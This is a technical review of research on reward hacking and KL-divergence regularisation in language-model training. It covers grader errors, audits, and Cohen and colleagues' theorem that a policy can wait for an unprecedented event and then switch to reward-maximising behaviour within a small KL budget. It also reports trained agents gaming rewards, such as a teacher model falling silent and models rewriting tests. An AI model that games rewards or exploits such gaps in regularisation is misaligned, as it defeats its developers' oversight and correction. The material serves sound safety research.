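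This is reasonable evidence that these two models do not have the heavy tails the theorem requires. It isn't conclusive for other models, since the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues suspect that future rewards could have heavier tails, because many real-world quantities do.

They also showed that ordinary training can produce the failure when the reward has a heavy tail. They trained a 1B model with PPO, treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. At first the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its proxy reward passed a billion.

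Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting each output's reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, and the theorem does not apply to any bounded reward. But limits can introduce their own errors. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and they are one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think training under a fixed β would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, perhaps along with the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a cap on the KL divergence. They argue, without proving it, that once the proxy reward is very large, a policy gains more by sacrificing the quality of its ordinary answers than by hacking less often.

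### A limit on the size of a change but not its direction

Verifiable rewards usually take only the values 0 and 1, so they have no heavy tails. But a grader that accepts some wrong answers gives a hack the same reward as a correct answer. Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of regularisation can then guarantee that the policy favours correct answers.

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and some hacks, and the accepted answers fall into two groups, A and B. In one possible world, the answers in A are correct and those in B are hacks. In another, the reverse is true. The grader gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so a training run that starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices produces the same samples, rewards and updates. A method that makes B less likely without making A less likely therefore reduces hacks in the first world but correct answers in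 the second. No method that relies only on the grader can guarantee fewer hacks in both worlds without also reducing correct answers, however many verdicts it collects.

A KL penalty is such a method, since the reference policy is the same in both worlds. It does limit how much the policy changes. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of the reference's answers that the grader accepts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of hacking can then change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which rules nothing out, although the earlier formula still gives a useful limit for rare hacks.

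Moya and colleagues illustrate the problem of direction with two accepted answers, one correct and one wrong. If the current policy already favours the correct answer more strongly than the reference does, a penalty that restores the reference's ratio between the two makes the wrong answer more likely. They also simulated a different regulariser, which penalises steep gradients in the reward, and scored the same runs under both labellings. Changing its weight changed which labelling benefited, but no weight they tried reduced hacks under both labellings without also reducing correct answers under at least one.

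The world with the labels reversed is often absurd. Nobody thinks that rewriting the test file is the right way to solve a programming problem, for example. Under the theorem, such knowledge counts as outside information about correctness and rules out one of the worlds. The file comparison in *Countdown-Code* uses this kind of knowledge. The theorem matters most for tasks where developers have no comparable way to tell which accepted answers are wrong.

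### Correcting the direction with audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted answers and use the results to steer each update. Let g be the gradient of the grader's acceptance rate, which is the direction ordinary training follows, and let h be the gradient of the probability of hacking, which they estimate from the hacks that auditors find. Simply subtracting a multiple of h can make correct answers less likely too, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. So they first remove the part of h that points along g:

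h⊥ = h − (h·g / g·g) · g

The update then follows g − λ · h⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers. Hacking falls if λ times the squared length of h⊥ exceeds h·g, the rate at which ordinary training would increase hacking.

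In the simulations with a small neural network, subtracting h directly reduced both correct answers and hacks at first, while the projected version increased correct answers and reduced hacks throughout. In the digit-rewriting task, ordinary training left almost every accepted answer wrong. Auditing every accepted answer led to 97.2 per cent correct, only two points more than auditing a quarter of them.

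The formal guarantee requires exact gradients and accurate audits that cover all the hacks the policy produces. Partial audits can work if the hacks they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest. Choosing what to audit at random helps, because weighting each discovered hack by one over its chance of selection gives the right estimate of h on average. But very sparse audits make that estimate noisy, and a single update could then increase hacking. The correction also does nothing if h points exactly along g, because every update that raises acceptance at the same rate then has the same immediate effect on hacking.

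### The reference's own mix

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's mixture of correct answers and hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the fact that, under the formula for the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference. If hacks make up 10 per cent of the reference's accepted answers to a prompt, they also make up 10 per cent of the best policy's accepted answers at every β. As β goes to zero, the best policy becomes the reference restricted to accepted answers, which is a quantiliser with q equal to the acceptance rate.

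Actual training differs from this because it takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 11 as the answer to 3 × 7 but rejects it for every other problem. Each time the model answers 11 to another problem, the update makes 11 less likely for that problem. Because the parameters are shared, 11 also becomes somewhat less likely for 3 × 7. If the grader instead accepts 11 for every problem, the updates reinforce it for all of them.

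Li and colleagues tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. These accepted wrong answers, or hacks, made up about 13 per cent of accepted answers before reinforcement learning. After training without a penalty, their average share was 2.5 per cent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and 16 per cent when all 64 had the same one. True accuracy was 97.4 per cent in the first case and 84.0 per cent in the second. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share of hacks no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

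A KL penalty therefore did harm when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of hacks back to the reference's level but lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. A policy with the reference's mix of hacks and correct answers could have reached at most about 87 per cent, even if the grader had accepted all its answers. The other five points were probably lost because the penalty also left some probability on answers that the grader rejected.

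The same pull toward the reference would help where training amplifies hacks. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, tripling the learning rate raised the share of hacks by 60 percentage points. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam optimiser, hacks took over completely and accuracy fell to zero. Keeping the reference's 13 per cent share of hacks would have been much better in both cases. A developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong can't easily tell whether the reference's mix is better or worse than the one training would reach.

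The number of errors in the grader doesn't determine true accuracy either. In another experiment, the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus a second wrong answer that differed from problem to problem. Li and colleagues compared removing the shared error with removing all the separate ones, which eliminates the same number of wrong acceptances. True accuracy was 98.7 per cent after removing the shared error and 90.9 per cent after removing the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The grader's reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so it didn't reveal when true accuracy was lower.

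These results come from a toy problem in which the experimenters planted the wrong answers, and even the shared error didn't reliably spread at low learning rates. Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis for language models. The result that training preserves the reference's ratio of hacks to correct answers is more general, because it follows from the formula whenever a grader rewards both equally.

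## When the reference is only a prediction of what humans would do

All the guarantees above compare the trained policy with its reference. Designers trust a reference because it imitates people, but a language model trained on human text only predicts what people would write, and it assigns some probability to things that no trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues examine the consequences. They call a policy trusted if designers can rely on it to avoid the particular outcomes they fear. The behaviour of a group of human demonstrators is one example. Designers would like to keep an AI system close to a trusted policy, but they have only a model's prediction of that policy to use as the reference.

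### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Imitation training makes KL(humans ‖ reference) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(policy ‖ reference) small. Neither limits KL(policy ‖ humans), which matters most to the designer.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. Suppose trusted humans never press a button, while the reference and the new policy both press it 0.5 per cent of the time. The policy's divergence from the reference is zero, because the two are identical. The humans' divergence from the reference is −log 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. Yet the policy's divergence from the humans is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. It stays infinite even if we make the humans' divergence from the reference arbitrarily small by lowering the 0.5 per cent while keeping it above zero.

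Optimisation can then enlarge the error. If the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action that no human would take, human behaviour diverges from the reference by only about a millionth of a nat. This is too little for imitation training to correct in practice. Yet under the formula for rare events, a policy allowed to diverge from the reference by up to 10 nats could take that action 76 per cent of the time.

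More data shrinks such errors slowly, even in familiar situations. Suppose a predictor initially treats every rate of button-pressing as equally likely. After n people decline to press the button, it should put the chance that the next person presses it at 1/(n + 2), so it needs about a million observations to bring that chance down to one in a million. In a situation nobody has faced before, it has no observations and must rely on its prior assumptions.

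### A careful predictor in a new situation

The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs have more initial weight. Each observation raises the weight of the programs that predicted it well. The predictor receives data on trusted humans' actions for a time, and its forecast of what they would do next becomes the reference policy.

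Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent earning close to the maximum reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to a permanently high reward is to seize control of the process that assigns it. The penalty therefore has to keep the agent away from near-maximal reward. According to the theorem, once some unprecedented event E has happened, a policy exists that earns nearly the maximum and has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ · ln 2 nats. Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event and the policy. The proof has five steps:

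1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that people will act to maximise the agent's reward.
2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of their weights.
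4. Every program has such a twin, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The predictor therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The log of the ratio never exceeds Δ · ln 2, so neither does its average, which is the KL divergence.

If Δ is 20 bits, the agent can follow the reward-maximising policy for at most 13.9 nats. (The published statement divides by log 2 where the proof allows multiplication, which makes the printed bound about twice as loose.)

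In one of the paper's examples, the event is an action likely to send an email to the White House. The twin hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until the first such email, and will pursue the agent's reward by any means from then on. This is absurd, but no record of past behaviour counts against it. A predictor that does not rule out unlikely hypotheses in advance must give it some weight, and more weight the simpler it is.

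The agent can also choose when to depart from the reference. The divergence over a whole run is the divergence before the event plus the expected divergence after it. So an agent that copies the reference while it waits uses none of its permitted divergence and has all of it left for the switch.

### What the cost depends on

Three of Δ's four parts are a fixed amount of code for searching through policies, a description of the reward, and a description of E. A program that searches for a policy with a reward above some threshold can be short, and Solomonoff induction penalises only a program's length, so the penalty can be small even if running the program would take an astronomical amount of computation.

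The fourth part is the threshold itself, which Cohen and colleagues admit is "harder to understand". It equals the target reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the whole history so far. They point out that one can lower the target slightly to make the product a simple number. A rough calculation suggests that to come within 0.1 per cent of the maximum, the program needs about ten bits for the leading digits, plus enough bits to state how many zeros come first. For a history containing a trillion bits of surprise, stating the number of zeros takes about 40 bits and a small overhead. The program also has to contain the length of the task, which adds bits in the same way. So neither the amount of training data nor the horizon appears directly in the bound, and their indirect effect is at most roughly logarithmic.

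The theorem doesn't show that the total is small in absolute terms. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed code as short but do not measure it. If Δ came to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the bound would be 693 nats, and enforcing a total budget of 10 or 20 nats would protect against this particular construction. The result is more worrying for a long-running agent whose budget grows with the length of its work.

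In the theorem, training the predictor on more data does little to make larger budgets safe. More data helps mainly by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, and this effect is extremely weak. The moment when the step count reaches a new power of two is always unprecedented, and the next such moment always comes before the history has doubled in length. To describe it, a program needs only the exponent n, which takes about log₂ n bits. Squaring the length of the history, for example from a million steps to a trillion, doubles n and adds one bit, so the budget required for this switch grows by only about 0.7 nats.

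Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that increases without limit. That event may come long after the agent has stopped operating, but the powers of two come while it is still running. As a practical parallel, they mention that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

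Replacing KL with total variation distance, which depends only on differences between probabilities, would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser limited in this way raises the probability of only the reward-maximising actions, even if the reference copies the trusted humans perfectly. With a perfect copy, a finite KL divergence would rule out anything those humans never do.

### The teacher who said nothing

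To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the open-weight language model Mixtral-8x7B without instruction training. Mixtral generated the student's lines in a written conversation between a teacher and a student, and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. The agent was a small network that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

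They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the network, which set how much of the episode's remaining KL budget to use at each token. Training ran for 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually over the first half to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

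With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A cheerful reply could score up to twice as much but took up more of the transcript, so a long run of empty exchanges scored more in total. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or reliably force empty replies, but it used almost all of that budget to shift toward the same behaviour.

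GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

These budgets sound strict, since e¹⁰ is only about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. This inference rests on a guess about human conversations, not a measurement. Mixtral's training text presumably also included some broken or repetitive transcripts, so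 part of the probability it gave to silence may have been an accurate prediction of such text.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

Most of the penalty for silence came at the start. After a few empty exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no penalty. The theorem's reward-maximising policy likewise incurs a penalty when it switches behaviour and little afterwards.

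This makes the average divergence per token misleading. Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. If the average determined how strange the behaviour was, the teacher would have become more normal.

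The effect grows with the length of the task. Suppose a developer caps the average divergence at 0.01 nats per token, and a switch to some harmful pattern adds 14 nats of divergence. Over 256 tokens the cap allows 2.56 nats, far too little to make the switch certain. Over 10,000 tokens it allows 100 nats, of which the switch uses 14 per cent, and over a million tokens the switch uses 0.14 per cent. A fixed penalty has a similar weakness. If the switch adds 0.1 to the reward in every later exchange, a penalty with β = 1 outweighs the gain only in tasks with fewer than about 140 exchanges.

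Developers usually add up the log-probability differences over all the tokens of an answer, as Lambert shows in code, which gives a total for each answer. The total in the theorem, however, covers everything an agent does after the unprecedented event, which may include thousands of answers and actions. A fixed limit on that total would constrain the agent much more than the same limit on each answer, but useful departures from the reference would count toward it too.

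One contributor to the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It would then keep the text natural but do little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat. This is an intuition, but it fits the experiment, where Mixtral gave each further silence a high probability once the conversation had fallen silent.

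On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues proposed penalising unusual summaries of a text as well as unusual tokens, to check for normality at several scales. Summarising two policies' outputs can never increase the KL divergence between them, so a summary penalty with the same reference and budget would add nothing. The penalty could help if its budget were tighter, or if the reference predicted summaries of human behaviour more accurately than it predicts the full text.

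### How much the theorem says about real models

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and real language models do not keep an explicit list of programs. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should worry anyone whose predictors are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the same bias toward short programs.

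The difference in computing power weakens the analogy more than the difference in form. The theorem's twins can search without limit for the best policy, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and could not carry out such a search. It may not need to, because a capable agent can do the searching itself, and the reference only has to give reasonable probability to the resulting actions. Whether it would do so for a complicated plan is an open empirical question.

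The experiment leaves the same question open. Cohen and colleagues divide their argument into four claims: an imitator must give some credence to actions its demonstrators would never take, an agent can exploit that credence, policies that nearly maximise reward are simple, and imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. They say they have not verified the third. Silence is a simple policy and probably earns the highest reward available, but its simplicity doesn't follow from its earning the highest reward. In another environment, the best policy might be an elaborate one that diverges from the reference by far more than 20 nats.

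The paper's evidence for its other claims comes from one environment and six trained agents, after they discarded a seventh that earned much less reward than the rest. The theorem proves only that a harmful policy with a small regularisation penalty exists, and an agent would still have to find it. The two-line counterexample has none of these limitations. It applies to any reference that gives positive probability to something the trusted humans never do. Every ordinary language model is such a reference, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability.

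### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is to change the reference so that it never overestimates the probability of a human action. Cohen and colleagues borrow this remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes an imitator designed this way and calls it "conservative". The later paper uses the term "pessimistic".

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it. When these hypotheses disagree, the minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

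Suppose an imitator has three hypotheses about how a programmer deals with a failing test.

| | Weight | Fix the bug | Report failure | Rewrite the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary Bayesian prediction | | 0.774 | 0.2115 | 0.0145 |
| Pessimistic prediction, α = 0.02 | | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

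The ordinary prediction averages the hypotheses and gives rewriting the test a probability of 1.45 per cent, which a policy with a budget of 1 nat could raise to 39 per cent. With α = 0.02, the top set contains A and B. A gives rewriting the test zero probability, so the imitator does too and no finite budget permits it. The imitator asks for help 20 per cent of the time. With α = 0.005, C joins the top set, no action has non-zero probability under all three hypotheses, and the imitator always asks. With α = 0.1, only A remains and the imitator never asks, which is a mistake if B is true.

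Two theorems turn this into a guarantee. First, the true hypothesis stays in the top set at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in a hundred thousand, that is 99 per cent. Second, while the truth is in the top set, the minimum can never exceed the demonstrator's real probability for any action. A smaller probability in the denominator means a larger log ratio, so

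KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator)

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the humans. The imitator doesn't have to disprove the twins from the earlier proof, because it gives no action more probability than the true hypothesis does. When the unprecedented event happens, any twin in the top set makes a different prediction from the true hypothesis, and that difference causes the imitator to ask for help.

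Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The protection is strongest against things the demonstrators never do. If they do something disastrous even very rarely, a KL budget still lets the policy do it far more often. To prevent that, designers would need to limit how much more likely each output can become than under the reference, as a quantiliser does.

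### The price in questions

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and of no use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer, because the expected sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The limit is finite but can be enormous. The designer has to keep α well below w, so reducing the true hypothesis's starting weight to a tenth raises the limit about ten-thousandfold. Under the program-length prior, each extra bit in the demonstrator's program multiplies the limit by 16. Showing the imitator many demonstrations beforehand can raise the true hypothesis's weight and so lower the limit.

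Their toy example suggests that the theorem's worst-case limit is far too pessimistic, at least for small problems. An imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run, or roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this problem would be about 10⁵⁰.

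The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. They leave open what happens when the best available hypothesis is only approximately right. They also cannot offer general guidance on choosing α, because a sensible choice depends on a starting weight that the designer has to guess.

### Attempts to approximate it

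The peer-reviewed version that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2025 still presents the remedy as a theoretical alternative. They know of no tractable way to compute it and no leading language model trained on this principle. A developer could train several models and take the minimum of their probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Models trained on the same text by the same method could all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation, and no disagreement would then prompt a question.

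*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar caution to block dangerous actions instead of imitating people. For each proposed action, the method selects the theory of the world with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. Once the true theory is the most plausible, any theory that beats it on this product must predict at least as much harm. The selected theory's prediction is then an upper limit on the real risk, and a guardrail can reject the action if that limit is too high. The true theory must again start with some weight, and the system needs data that carry information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. The basic version of the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

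*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a more practical related method for groups of models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections it abstains. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0, and s is 2, the two averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so the algorithm accepts the answer half the time. If only one of the three models could have produced an answer, the two lowest probabilities are both 0, so the algorithm never accepts it.

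With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability that the algorithm returns a given answer equals the lowest probability any model gives it. This is the pessimistic rule applied to a small group of models, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking a question. In general, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, regardless of what counts as unsafe or which models are safest. The algorithm needs only samples and probabilities, which language models can supply.

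Even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same text, which can make the algorithm abstain often. If Z is the sum, over all answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give each answer, the chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With R = 10, the algorithm abstains 35 per cent of the time if Z = 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time if Z = 0.001. To answer half the prompts in the second case, it would need an R of about 700, which loosens the safety guarantee in proportion. Kalai and colleagues report experiments on synthetic distributions and image generation, and leave ways of increasing the overlap between language models mostly to future work. They combine finished models rather than train a policy on a reward, so nobody has yet seen how a strong optimiser would behave with such a consensus as its reference.

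*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to address the abstentions. The new version adds a guarantee of liveness, the distributed-computing term for a system's ability to keep producing results, and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a particular task. Like the original, it depends on having enough safe models in the group.

### What the remedy would withhold

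Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit the potential of superhuman systems. They claim to offer a way to build "decently-superhuman" systems that avoid catastrophe, but not a way to reach the best possible performance.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how serious this limit is. One argued that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that a person who can extrapolate a reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour there too. A third suggestion was that rewards extrapolate further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps towards it.

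The last comment points to a limitation that better approximations would not remove. The pessimistic imitator gives little or no probability to an unfamiliar step, however useful, if under even one credible hypothesis the demonstrator would not take it. It then defers to the demonstrator, who can confirm that the step is acceptable only by choosing it. If the goal is a cure that no human knows how to find, the demonstrator does not know which steps would lead to it.

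## When the desired behaviour is rare or absent under the reference

A cure that no human knows how to find seems far from anything a model of human behaviour would produce. KL divergence gives "far" an exact meaning, so one can calculate when a reference policy favours the useful behaviour over a hack and when it favours the hack.

### Distance in nats

If the reference gives an output once in N samples, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log N from the reference. For an output that appears once in a million samples, that is 13.8 nats. If several outputs would serve equally well, only their combined probability matters, because the policy can produce them in the same proportions as the reference does.

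These distances add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 200 decisions, and the reference makes each one correctly half the time. A policy that always makes all 200 correctly is 200 · log 2, or about 139 nats, from the reference. If the task takes 20,000 tokens, the average is only 0.007 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for no change.

| Chance of the right choice at each decision | Chance of 200 right choices | Distance (nats) | Nats per token over 20,000 tokens |
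|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 2.0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 21 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 139 | 0.007 |

The distance also depends on how many wrong choices still count as success. If any 150 right choices out of 200 are enough, the distance in the last row falls from 139 nats to about 28.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies reasoning models trained without known answers, also relies on summing KL divergence across positions. If a strategy departs from the reference by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions, its total divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, incurred most of its penalty at the start. A limit on total divergence can therefore restrict sustained skill more than a single switch to a strange pattern.

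However small β is, the regularised policy cannot produce an output that has exactly zero probability under the reference. In language models, such zeros arise when, for example, a sampling filter discards unlikely tokens or the system lacks a necessary tool. A probability of one in 10⁶⁰ is effectively zero for a method that has to sample an output before reinforcing it. This is roughly the chance of getting 200 decisions in a row right when each has a probability of one half. But if a check rewards each decision separately, the policy samples the right choice in about half its attempts and can learn the decisions one at a time. Behaviour that is many nats from the reference can therefore still be easy to learn.

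A new result can also be close to the reference. Nobody may ever have multiplied two particular 30-digit numbers, but if the reference model gets each of the 200 steps right 99 per cent of the time, a policy that always finds the product is only about 2 nats away. New theorems and medicines therefore support the third premise, that useful behaviour lies further from the reference as systems improve, only if the steps leading to them are unlikely under the reference.

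### A good answer rarer than the hack

In the three-answer example, the good answer had a reference probability of 0.09 and the hack 0.01. Suppose the task is harder and the good answer's probability is 0.009, while the hack's is still 0.01. The ordinary answer has the remaining 0.981, and the rewards are unchanged.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
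| very large (the reference) | 0.981 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.03 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.07 | −0.012 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.16 | −0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.042 | 0.343 | 0.73 | −0.301 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.953 | 1.92 | −0.937 |

Optimising with any finite β lowers the true reward here, so it is best not to optimise at all. Best-of-n with any n above 1 and quantilisers with any q below 1 also lower it.

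The general condition follows from the formula for the best policy. Write t for 1/β. As t increases, the probability of each output changes at the rate policy(y) · (r(y) − E[r]), so outputs that score above the current average become more likely. Multiplying by the true reward and summing over all outputs gives

rate of change of E[true] = E[true · r] − E[true] · E[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. At t = 0 the current policy is the reference, so slight optimisation helps only if the two rewards covary positively under the reference. Here the covariance is −0.011, compared with 0.061 in the original example.

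When the ordinary answer scores zero on both rewards and everything else is rare, each output contributes to the covariance between the rewards roughly its reference probability times its proxy reward times its true reward. The good answer adds 0.009 and the hack subtracts 0.02, so the covariance is negative. The hack scores twice as much on the proxy, so the good answer would have to be about twice as common as the hack to make the covariance positive. Making both answers a thousand times rarer in the original example would leave the covariance positive, so the sign depends on their relative frequency, not on distance alone.

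The condition applies only to the first step away from the reference. Suppose the proxy ranks the answers correctly at the top, so that a hack with probability 0.01 scores 1 and a good answer with probability 0.0001 scores 2. As β decreases, the true reward first falls to about −0.16, near β = 0.28, and then rises towards 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this pattern "reward grokking". According to its main theorem, expected true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods, whatever the true reward function. That is too broad as stated, because there can be several turning points if the true reward alternates between good and bad as the proxy score rises. An early decline doesn't prove that stronger optimisation would fail, but a developer without a trustworthy measure of true reward would have little reason to continue.

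### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. The correlation is 0.58 in the original three-answer example but −0.36 when the good answer is rarer, so the reward in that case is not a proxy under this definition.

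Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the reference's average of

(policy(y)/reference(y) − 1)²

Let ρ be the correlation, and let g be the rise in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. A bound of this kind guarantees that the true reward improves when

g > √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)

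This holds because the proxy can be split into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the right-hand side, so any larger rise in the proxy's average must include a gain in true reward.

The condition becomes very demanding when the policy is far from the reference. A policy that always gives an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has a χ² divergence of about a million. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 436 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also starts from a known correlation and uses the χ² divergence in its calculations.

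Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring how much two policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there, because penalties on action probabilities alone ignore where those actions lead. They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Penalising this divergence gave a higher true reward than penalising differences between action probabilities in every environment, and the χ² version was generally less sensitive to the choice of penalty weight than the KL version.

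### Coverage

Theorists describe how well a reference supports some target policy with a coverage coefficient:

C = E_target[ target(y)/reference(y) ]

The average is over the target policy's outputs. A smaller coefficient means better coverage, and the minimum is 1. If the target always gives one output with reference probability p, the coefficient is 1/p. That is about 11 for the good answer in the original example, 111 for the rarer one and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for the task with 200 fifty-fifty decisions. The coefficient equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of the target from the reference.

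Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this coefficient to work out how much true reward an imperfect proxy can deliver. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on outputs drawn from the reference. They prove that for any selection algorithm there is a problem on which it falls short of a target policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The algorithm can draw unlimited samples, but it lacks information it needs about the true reward. A small average error can hide large errors on outputs the reference almost never gives, as in the data-cleaning example.

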